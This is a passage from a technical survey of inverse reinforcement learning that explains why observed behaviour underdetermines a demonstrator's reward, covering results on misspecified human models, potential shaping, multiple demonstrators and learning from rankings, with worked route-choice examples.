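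For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy. A driver who always takes route B could be a good planner who likes B, someone who takes B out of habit whatever their preferences, or a planner who hates B and always picks the worst route. Watching the driver in more environments does not rule out any of these, because a planner can specify the driver's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards. For any policy the learner adopts, some possible reward makes that policy's loss, compared with the best policy, at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

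Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three unhelpful pairs come close to this limit:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
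- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for every other action;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A preference for simplicity also cannot determine the sign of the reward, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The β = −1 case above is an example of this.

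These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of human preferences is much more complex than the unhelpful pairs. They support this by pointing to the detail it would need, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures.

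They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about planners or rewards that it cannot derive from observation. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one of these. It excludes both the perverse planner and the planner that acts purely from habit, but it also attributes every consistent habit to the reward.

### Learning the demonstrator's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how much a learner could infer with weaker assumptions than Boltzmann rationality. One of their examples is a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes mistakes are random cannot tell that the student underestimated the work, and one that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the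 night.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Because behaviour alone does not determine both how a demonstrator plans and what its rewards are, the paper adds one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the demonstrator's reward on some tasks and uses those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans. The other version assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the learner starts with a model of an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Both versions model the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm.

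The tests used randomly generated 14×14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares and 8,000 demonstrated policies. One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five had systematic biases. Of these five, one was short-sighted, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was overconfident about the results of its moves, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score was the true return from optimising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published results over the six demonstrators in each group.

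| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started as optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner for an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was more reliable than assuming one, since both learned versions did well in both columns of the table. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from using an approximate network was much larger than this benefit. In the table, this is true only for demonstrators without noise. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98 percent and the learned planners between 86 and 89 percent. When the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than either learned version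 because its model of them was wrong.

The exact planner's score of 96 percent on mostly biased demonstrators is surprising, but the scoring method probably explains it. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do nearly as well as possible by finding the best square and staying there, and a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square shows the learner where it is. The experiment is therefore a milder test of systematic error than one in which the demonstrator's bias leads it to the wrong square.

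Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the inferred rewards produced almost no return, averaging 2.6 percent when the planner and rewards were adjusted together and −3.9 percent when they were adjusted alternately. Yet the version that adjusted them together predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the version with initial training. Its average return was also the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the planner had learned the behaviour and barely used the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect this combination of good predictions of behaviour and a worthless reward.

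### When irrational behaviour is more informative

If the learner knows the demonstrator's bias, the bias can help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) creates biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the maximum over actions with a softer version gives Boltzmann noise. Changing the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discount factor or the number of planning steps gives short-sightedness. Other changes alter how the demonstrator perceives gains and losses, or make it value the best moment instead of the total reward.

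They tested these demonstrators in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the exact bias and computed the probability of each reward from the demonstrations. After 30 steps, every type of bias except the altered perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did, and optimism revealed the most.

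In the three-route example, an optimal demonstrator takes A whether the weight on fast roads is 0.1 or 10. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 takes A on 37 percent of trips if the weight is 0.1 and almost always if it is 10, so a learner can infer the size of the weight from the mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy identifies the reward exactly even though an optimal demonstrator's policy contains no information about it. However, the learner must know β. Otherwise, the three-route demonstrations again reveal only βθ.

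A driving simulation gave a similar result. A car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the demonstrations reduced the learner's uncertainty by only 0.004, out of a maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the reduction was 0.696, about half the maximum. This short-sighted driver revealed a strong preference for speed by going off the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate short-sightedly to be more informative, though the informative behaviour in this example would be dangerous on a real road.

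The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the results were often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities. The harm from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of bias.

Demonstrations can do harm because evidence accumulates in the wrong direction. Suppose a driver wants fast roads but wrongly believes that they are jammed, and takes C on six trips, B on three and A on one. The learner starts with equal probabilities for a weight of 1 and a weight of −1, and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. Each trip by C multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by e², each trip by A divides them by e², and trips by B have no effect. After ten trips, the odds have moved from even to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, against the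 true weight.

Even an imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias can help the learner. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse, also helped. All the demonstrators were simulated, because researchers cannot choose a real person's biases or check that person's true reward.

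### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relation between errors in the model of the demonstrator and errors in the inferred reward. They first showed that, when actions are continuous, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close as desired to the model in relative entropy, in every state and under every reward, and whose most likely actions are those in the dataset. Even so, the squared error in the weights inferred from that dataset is more than half the largest possible value.

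The construction puts the error where it will do the most damage. Suppose the actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner observes a single action. The demonstrator follows the assumed model unless its weight is below 0.001, in which case it is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator's policy is still almost the same overall as the model's. The observed action is strong evidence of a very small weight to someone who knows about this deviation, but a learner who does not can infer a completely different weight. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at exactly the actions that end up in the dataset.

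Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be concave in the weights, with a curvature of at least c in every direction. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the relative entropy of the demonstrator's policy from the model's policy at the true weights, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

When data are plentiful, the average log-probability of the behaviour is at least as high under the fitted weights as under the true weights. Because of the curvature, the improvement is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of weights. It also cannot exceed the relative entropy at the true weights, since relative entropy cannot be negative.

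In the three-route example, c is the smallest variance of the feature count over the range of weights considered. If the habitual driver's true weight is 0.83 and the learner infers zero, the variance between those weights is at least 0.48 and the relative entropy is 0.68, so the squared error can be at most 2.8, and it is actually 0.69. If the range must also include a weight of 5, where the model gives route A a probability close to 1, the smallest variance drops to about 0.007 and the limit on the squared error rises to about 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for demonstrators who rarely make mistakes.

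Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases, such as that of a demonstrator who discounts the future more heavily than the learner assumes. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the formula gives an upper limit of 720 on the relative entropy between the two policies. That relative entropy could not exceed about 201 anyway, so the formula is useful only when the two discount factors are very close.

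A demonstrator with wrong beliefs about the environment is a clearer example of a model error that grows gradually. In the gamble, suppose the true odds are even and the demonstrator's weight on the payoff is 1, but the demonstrator believes the chance of winning is q, so the gamble seems worth 6q − 3. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the true odds, and fits the choices by maximum likelihood, infers a weight of 4 − 6q. This weight is 0.7 if q is 55 percent and 0.4 if q is 60 percent. The error is proportional to the mistake in q, which agrees with the paper's optimistic message. But if q is above two-thirds, the inferred weight is negative, which would mean that the demonstrator prefers to lose money.

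In all of the experiments, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model. In three small grids, the demonstrator either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the demonstrator either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to copy the combined games and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model was a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one. As the human policy's share of the mixture increased, the inferred reward became more accurate.

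These experiments are encouraging but limited. In each one, the learner had to infer only a single number, either the size of the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. In the test with human data, the model also improved through a series of changes that was certain to end at the right policy, whereas someone who models real people does not know which changes lead there.

Skalse and Abate study which errors still allow the learner to infer a good enough reward from unlimited data. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their weaker one requires it only to have the same optimal policies. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes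 of an action without changing its expected reward.

They also prove that a model is robust to a wrong assumption exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict after a harmless change to the reward. A model is therefore robust to an unknown temperature. For example, a demonstrator with β = 5 behaves as a model that assumes β = 1 would predict if the reward were five times as large, and multiplying the reward by 5 is harmless. The habitual driver fails both standards if the true reward favours A, because the model with one feature per route can explain the driver's choices only with a reward that makes B optimal.

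*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wrong assumptions about the environment. None of the three common behavioural models is robust to a wrong transition function, even by the weaker standard. Models whose predictions do not change under potential shaping are also not robust to a wrong discount factor.

In the gamble, an error of one percentage point in the odds can lead a planner to choose the wrong action. Suppose winning and losing have separate rewards, with true values of 3 and −3, and the safe option is worth 1. The true chance of winning is 51 percent, which the demonstrator knows, but the learner assumes 50 percent. The gamble is worth 0.06 to the demonstrator, so the learner can infer only that the values of winning and losing average 0.06. Values of 3.06 and −2.94 satisfy this condition, but so do 300.06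 and −299.94. At the true odds, the larger pair makes the gamble worth about 6, so a planner using it would gamble, although the safe option is better.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, likewise conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The positive result of Hong and colleagues rests on a different assumption, that the demonstrations determine a unique reward, and they say that they set ambiguity aside. The assumption holds when there is a single weight on the payoff, as in the example of the overconfident gambler, and small errors then stay small. With separate rewards for winning and losing, many pairs of values fit equally well, and a small error in the odds can be harmless for some pairs and serious for others. Penalising large squared rewards would exclude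 the pair 300.06 and −299.94, but it would favour a value of 0.06 for both outcomes, which would mean that the demonstrator did not care whether the gamble paid off.

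## Rewards that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

The gamble's separate rewards for winning and losing are another case where many rewards fit the same behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity about the reward from the ambiguity about which policy fits the demonstrations. Maximum entropy resolves the ambiguity about the policy by selecting a single distribution over trajectories, but it does not determine which reward explains that policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the maximum causal entropy and relative entropy methods among the heuristics that select one reward without guaranteeing that it is the true one.

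The ambiguity between rewards doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour in the same setting. But Rolland and colleagues give the example of an economist who wants to predict the effect of a new tax on financial trades. Knowing the investors' current policy is not enough, because the tax will change how they trade.

### One distribution, many weights

The three-route example had only one feature, so it gave a single weight of 0.83. Suppose the learner also counts slow stretches of road, with 0 on route A, 1 on B and 2 on C. Every route has two stretches in total, so adding the same amount to both weights raises all three returns equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The trips determine only the difference between the weights, which is 0.83.

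The trips are consistent with a driver who likes fast roads (weights of 0.83 for fast stretches and 0 for slow ones), a driver who dislikes slow roads (0 and −0.83), and a driver who enjoys all driving but fast roads slightly more (10.83 and 10). If a new route with three slow stretches opened, only the third driver would prefer it to route A.

These weights all have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not favour any of them, and the answer may depend on where the algorithm starts. Each gradient step changes the two weights by equal and opposite amounts. An algorithm that starts with both at zero ends at 0.42 and −0.42, while one that starts with both at 10 ends at 10.42 and 9.58. A penalty on the squares of the weights would select 0.42 and −0.42. The relative entropy method's penalty on their absolute sizes would shrink the difference between the weights, but it would not determine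 how to divide that difference between a positive weight on fast roads and a negative weight on slow ones.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for soft-optimal policies, two sets of reward weights produce the same trajectory distribution exactly when the loss is flat along the line between them. The flat directions are the same at every set of weights, so a designer can look for them at any one set. If there are none, the best-fitting weights are unique.

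Unique weights can still be wrong, because the designer chose the features. Suppose the only feature is a scenic view on route A. The demonstrator takes A on 60 percent of trips, and matching that share gives a unique weight of ln 3, or about 1.10. If route A closed, this model would predict an even split between B and C, whereas the model based on fast stretches would predict 70 percent of trips on B. More observations of the same kind can decide between these two models because they predict different behaviour, but can't decide between rewards that predict the same behaviour.

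### What a noisy policy reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards remain when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and allows any reward for each state and action. Let λ be the weight on the entropy bonus, which is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature β. With this weight, the soft Bellman equations make ln π(a|s) equal to (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ. Substituting r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] for Q(s,a), where E averages over the next state s′, and solving for the reward gives

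r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not the soft value V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v of the state can take its place. To see why, define a reward by putting v into the formula. Then r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ ln π(a|s) + v(s), and its softened maximum over the actions is

λ ln Σ exp((λ ln π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

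because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward. With a discount factor below 1, those equations have only one solution, which means that v is the soft value and π is the soft-optimal policy.

The rewards compatible with the policy are therefore exactly

λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], for any function v.

This leaves one free number per state. On a 50×50 grid with four actions, a reward consists of 10,000 numbers. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides 7,500 independent constraints and leaves 2,500 numbers free. A relative entropy method with a known baseline policy μ(a|s) has the same problem, because the first term becomes λ ln(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) but v is still free.

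The terms containing v are potential shaping. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, and that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so when the environment is unknown. The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns one known environment, where shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. A flawless demonstrator leaves more ambiguity.

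As in the earlier comparison of optimal and Boltzmann demonstrators, noise helps because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much the actions differ in value. If a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses one action 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, the values Q of the two actions differ by λ ln(0.8/0.2) = λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. A 99–1 split implies a difference of about 4.60λ. A flawless demonstrator chooses the better action every time, so its choices show only which action has the higher value.

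The learner has to know λ to use this information, since otherwise it cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the reward. The difference is also a difference in Q, which combines the reward for the action with the value of the states that follow, and the policy does not show how much of Q comes from each.

### A shaped reward in a changed environment

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action a leads to state X and action b leads to state Y, and from either state the only move is back to the start. The true reward is 1 for action a and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the demonstrator chooses action a 73 percent of the time.

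Now let v be 5 at X and 0 elsewhere. Shaping changes the reward for a to

1 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5,

and the reward for the move from X back to the start rises from 0 to 5. The rewards for b and for the move from Y stay at 0. From the start, a is worth −3.5 now and 5 one step later, which comes to −3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 1. This is the same advantage over b as before, so the shaped reward also predicts that the demonstrator takes a 73 percent of the time.

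The two rewards disagree if the environment changes. Suppose that a now leads to a new state Z, where v is 0. Under the true reward, a is still better than b by 1, because the demonstrator valued the action itself. Under the shaped reward, a carries a penalty of 3.5 that was previously offset by reaching X. Nothing offsets it at Z, so the learner takes a only 3 percent of the time.

Fu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when it subtracts the value of the state that the action actually leads to. If the reward subtracts the value of a fixed destination and the action later leads somewhere else, the subtracted value no longer cancels the value of the new destination.

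### The feasible reward set

Some researchers no longer try to select one reward and estimate all the candidates instead. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or within a stated gap of optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from an earlier description of this set for a flawless demonstrator:

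r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − ζ(s,a).

Here ζ(s,a) is how far action a falls short of the best action in state s. It is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Cao and colleagues' formula has the known quantity λ ln π(a|s) in place of −ζ(s,a). The behaviour of a noisy demonstrator therefore leaves only v undetermined, while that of a flawless one leaves both v and ζ unknown.

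Poiani and colleagues asked whether adding worse demonstrators could narrow the set of feasible rewards. One of their motivating examples is a racing team that can observe test drivers and young drivers as well as professionals. In their model, one demonstrator is optimal, and each of the others has a known upper limit ξ on its suboptimality gap in every state. A feasible reward must make the first demonstrator optimal and keep each of the others within its limit.

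In their simplest example, the two demonstrators take different actions. The optimal demonstrator's choice shows that its action has at least as high a reward as the other action, and the limit shows that the difference is at most ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, only 19 percent of the pairs of rewards consistent with the optimal demonstrator's choice remain feasible. If ξ is 1 or more, the additional demonstrator rules out nothing.

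A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one is also uninformative, since only its different choices constrain ζ. Choices it makes more often constrain ζ more tightly. Suppose an optimal driver always takes route A, and a second driver, who takes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 percent of trips, loses at most 0.2 per trip on average. Then

0.3ζ(B) + 0.1ζ(C) ≤ 0.2,

so B is at most 0.67 worse than A. The limit on C is 2, which has no effect if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

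The extra constraints apply only to ζ, so they do not rule out potential shaping. Poiani and colleagues found that estimating the narrower set takes more samples than the ordinary problem with one demonstrator. Their approach requires knowing the limits and observing an optimal demonstrator. Methods without an optimal demonstrator need other evidence, such as rankings of the demonstrations.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward

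To remove shaping, the learner needs to see the same reward at work under different conditions. Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments. The formula for compatible rewards applies to both, so in every state and for every action

λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

There is one equation for each state and action, and two unknown values for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that if the conditions differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour in their setting. If the equations have no solution, the demonstrators do not share a reward or at least one of them does not choose as the model assumes.

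In the example with states X and Y, suppose a second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5. Under the true reward, this demonstrator also takes action a 73 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, action a would be worth −3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = −1 relative to b, and the demonstrator would take it only 27 percent of the time. The second demonstrator's behaviour therefore rules out the shaped reward.

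The two discount factors must not be too similar. If Δ is the reward of a minus that of b, and D is the reward at X minus that at Y, then the patient demonstrator reveals Δ + 0.9D and the impatient one Δ + 0.5D. The difference between the two measurements is 0.4D. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the difference would be only 0.01D, and an error of 0.05 in measuring it would change the estimate of D by 5. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of their result depends on this kind of sensitivity.

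An unmodelled difference between the demonstrators can also make the learner infer the wrong reward. Suppose the impatient demonstrator makes more mistakes, with λ = 2, and takes a only 62 percent of the time. A learner that assumes λ = 1 for both infers that Δ + 0.9D = 1 and Δ + 0.5D = 0.5. The solution is D = 1.25 and Δ = −0.125, so the learner concludes that a is slightly worse than b and that the demonstrators want to reach X. Because the equations have a solution, the learner has no sign of the error.

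Changing the environment does not always help either. Suppose the second demonstrator has the original discount factor, but action a leads to Z instead of X. The reward shaped only at X then does not fit the second demonstrator, but a reward with v = 5 at both X and Z fits both. If action a later leads to Y, the learner again mistakenly prefers b.

Rolland and colleagues gave a computable test for whether the conditions differ enough. It uses a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a, in which I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) sit side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one of the 2n unknown values free. With three demonstrators, the corresponding rank is 3n −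 1. Small errors in the transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

If the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler: for every non-constant function of the state, there must be some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value. The example with X and Y fails this test because the action doesn't affect the expected next value of a function that has one value at the start and another at both X and Y. The second discount factor shows that a is better than b, but adding 0.9 to the reward of both actions at the start and subtracting 1 at X and Y would still not change behaviour.

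Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it easier to identify, and using fewer features makes it easier still. If no combination of the features gives every state and action the same reward, the learner may even recover its additive constant.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its current one, such as the weather. A driver may enjoy sunny days, but no route affects the weather, so a reward for sunshine changes none of the driver's decisions. Missing this reward would matter if the learner later had to choose which days to travel. Because the reward often cannot be fully identified, Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which rewards that fit two demonstrators produce an optimal policy in a particular third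 environment.

A single demonstrator with a deadline can sometimes provide the same evidence as two demonstrators. At the last decision before the deadline, the demonstrator has no future reward to consider except any known final reward. In the example, the demonstrator would choose action a at that point 73 percent of the time under the true reward and 3 percent under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others, show that a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, every state can be reached in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

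### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Fu and colleagues, needs only one demonstrator and one environment, but it restricts the reward. Its discriminator examines single steps instead of whole trajectories, and estimates the chance that a step came from the demonstrator as

d = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π is the learner's current policy.

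If f can depend freely on the state and action, training ends with f(s,a) = ln π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. This is the compatible reward with λ = 1 and v = 0. It favours whatever the demonstrator usually did, even if the reason disappears. For example, if the demonstrator took action a to reach something valuable at X, the learner would still prefer a after that action stopped leading to X.

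Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward and depends only on the state, while h absorbs the shaping. They assume that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect. Under these assumptions, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the soft value plus a constant. The reward g remains correct when the transition probabilities change. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, they report recovering the true reward exactly.

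Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in their connection condition, and that Fu and colleagues' result fails under some readings. For instance, if there is only one action, watching the demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward, no matter how the states connect. The corrected condition links two states if different actions in some earlier state can lead to them. In a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. The same holds in a random environment if each state offers enough different actions. Rolland and colleagues note that the exact condition for environments in general is the one they found for two demonstrators with different discount factors.

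Cao and colleagues also show how to check whether any reward that depends only on the state can explain a policy. For example, no such reward can explain why a driver takes one of two roads 80 percent of the time if both lead to the same place.

A policy can also pass the check when the true reward depends on the action. In the example, the demonstrator takes a 73 percent of the time because the action itself is worth 1. A state-only learner can reproduce this by making X worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, more than Y. If a is then changed to lead to Y, the learned reward gives both actions the same value and the learner takes each half the time, but the demonstrator would still take a 73 percent of the time. If the demonstrator had wanted to reach X instead, the learner would be right. The original behaviour is the same in both cases, so the learner relies on the assumption that the demonstrator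 values states rather than actions.

### Choosing one reward from the compatible set

When no second demonstrator is available and a state-only reward is implausible, the learner can choose a compatible reward by some other rule, but a preference for simplicity may not be enough to single one out. In the example, a single non-zero entry can explain the policy, and that entry could be 1 for a, −1 for b, 1.11 at X, or −1.11 at Y.

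Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use more specific preferences to choose among compatible rewards. They study demonstrators who have a deadline and whose rewards can change over time. Because the rewards can change, the deadline no longer provides the evidence it would if they were constant. One method works backwards from the deadline, keeping the same reward for as long as the policy allows. They prove that this finds a compatible reward with the fewest possible changes. The other method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. That problem is difficult to solve exactly, so they use a standard approximation.

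They tested the first method on a 5×5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes at the right times. When it had to estimate the policy from trajectories, it needed 8 million of them to do the same. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. This is a lot of data for a grid of 25 squares, though with less data the method errs towards simpler explanations.

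They tested the second method with a reward that had two features, one for a home square and one for a water square, whose weights drifted over time. They then moved the learned reward to a grid with barriers and to a grid where the agent tended to get stuck on some squares. The table gives the log-likelihood of behaviour that was optimal for the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

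| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the few-feature reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Policy from the original grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The few-feature reward came closest to the true reward on both grids. Maximum entropy did worse than reusing the old policy, even though it had the true features. However, it had to explain a changing reward with a constant one. The test also favoured the new method because the true reward consisted of two features. The results show that a correct assumption about structure can lead to a reward that transfers well, but not how the method performs when the assumption is wrong.

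In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select, from all the compatible rewards, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. They call it the canonical least-squares reward. They make no claim about the structure of the true reward, and they state that the canonical reward is a representative of the compatible set and does not remove the ambiguity.

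This rule always gives a unique answer, so it is possible to study how fast an estimate converges. The procedure first estimates the demonstrator's policy and then computes the canonical reward from it. If the policy belongs to a class with a fixed number of parameters, and every policy in the class gives each action at least some minimum probability, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps. This error is the distance from the canonical reward, which may differ from the true reward.

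In the example, the canonical reward is about 0.15 for a, −0.40 for b, 0.13 at X and −0.36 at Y. It attributes a little over half of the demonstrator's preference to the action and the rest to the destination. If a is changed to lead to Y, this reward predicts that the demonstrator takes a 63 percent of the time. The correct figure is 73 percent if the demonstrator valued the action and 50 percent if it valued reaching X, so the prediction is wrong in both cases.

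## Learning from rankings, failures and known levels of skill

People who collect demonstrations often know things that can help choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. They may know which attempts failed, which of two attempts was better, or roughly how skilled each demonstrator is.

Demonstrators of different quality can reveal information about the rewards that a flawless demonstrator doesn't. Suppose a driver always takes route A, and the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and −100 for C, which crosses an unsafe bridge. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for both other routes fits the driver's choices perfectly, but if A closes, a planner with this reward is as likely to choose C as B. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) proved that decision problems like this exist in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, which they wrote in 2011 and Castro posted almost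 unchanged in 2019.

Their remedy is to sort demonstrators into ranks and look for weights that give each rank a higher return than the rank below, by the widest possible margins. They tested it on a 16×16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, a difference that the optimal policy did not show. With four ranks of demonstrators, the method learned to prefer even rows and did at least 20 percent better than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which was given only the optimal policy. The lower ranks supplied the missing information because they differed mainly in which rows they used.

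### Failed demonstrations

A label of success or failure is the simplest kind of ranking. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson added terms to the maximum entropy problem so that the learner matches the feature counts of successful demonstrations and is pushed away from those of failed ones. Brown, Goo and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) that this method needs a label for every demonstration and a reward that is linear in known features.

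Labeling an attempt a failure does not identify where it went wrong. A robot that carries a plate to the rack and drops it at the last moment has done most of the task correctly. Feature counts cover the whole trajectory, so a learner that moves away from the failure can also move away from its good parts. Successful demonstrations help by showing which features successes and failures share. With failures alone, the learner needs other information. In a 2011 method by Grollman and Billard, a person divided the failed attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short, which places the goal between the two groups.

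### Rankings in place of frequencies

Brown and colleagues introduced a method called T-REX that learns from an ordered list of demonstrations, none of which has to be good. Let R(τ) be the sum of the learned rewards along trajectory τ. For two trajectories, the model gives the probability that τ₂ is the better one as

exp(R(τ₂)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))).

The loss is the sum of −ln of this probability over all pairs in which τ₂ ranks higher. The exponential rule is the same as in the maximum entropy model, but the choice is between two trajectories instead of all possible ones. The learner therefore does not have to calculate Z and can fit the reward without a model of the environment or new samples.

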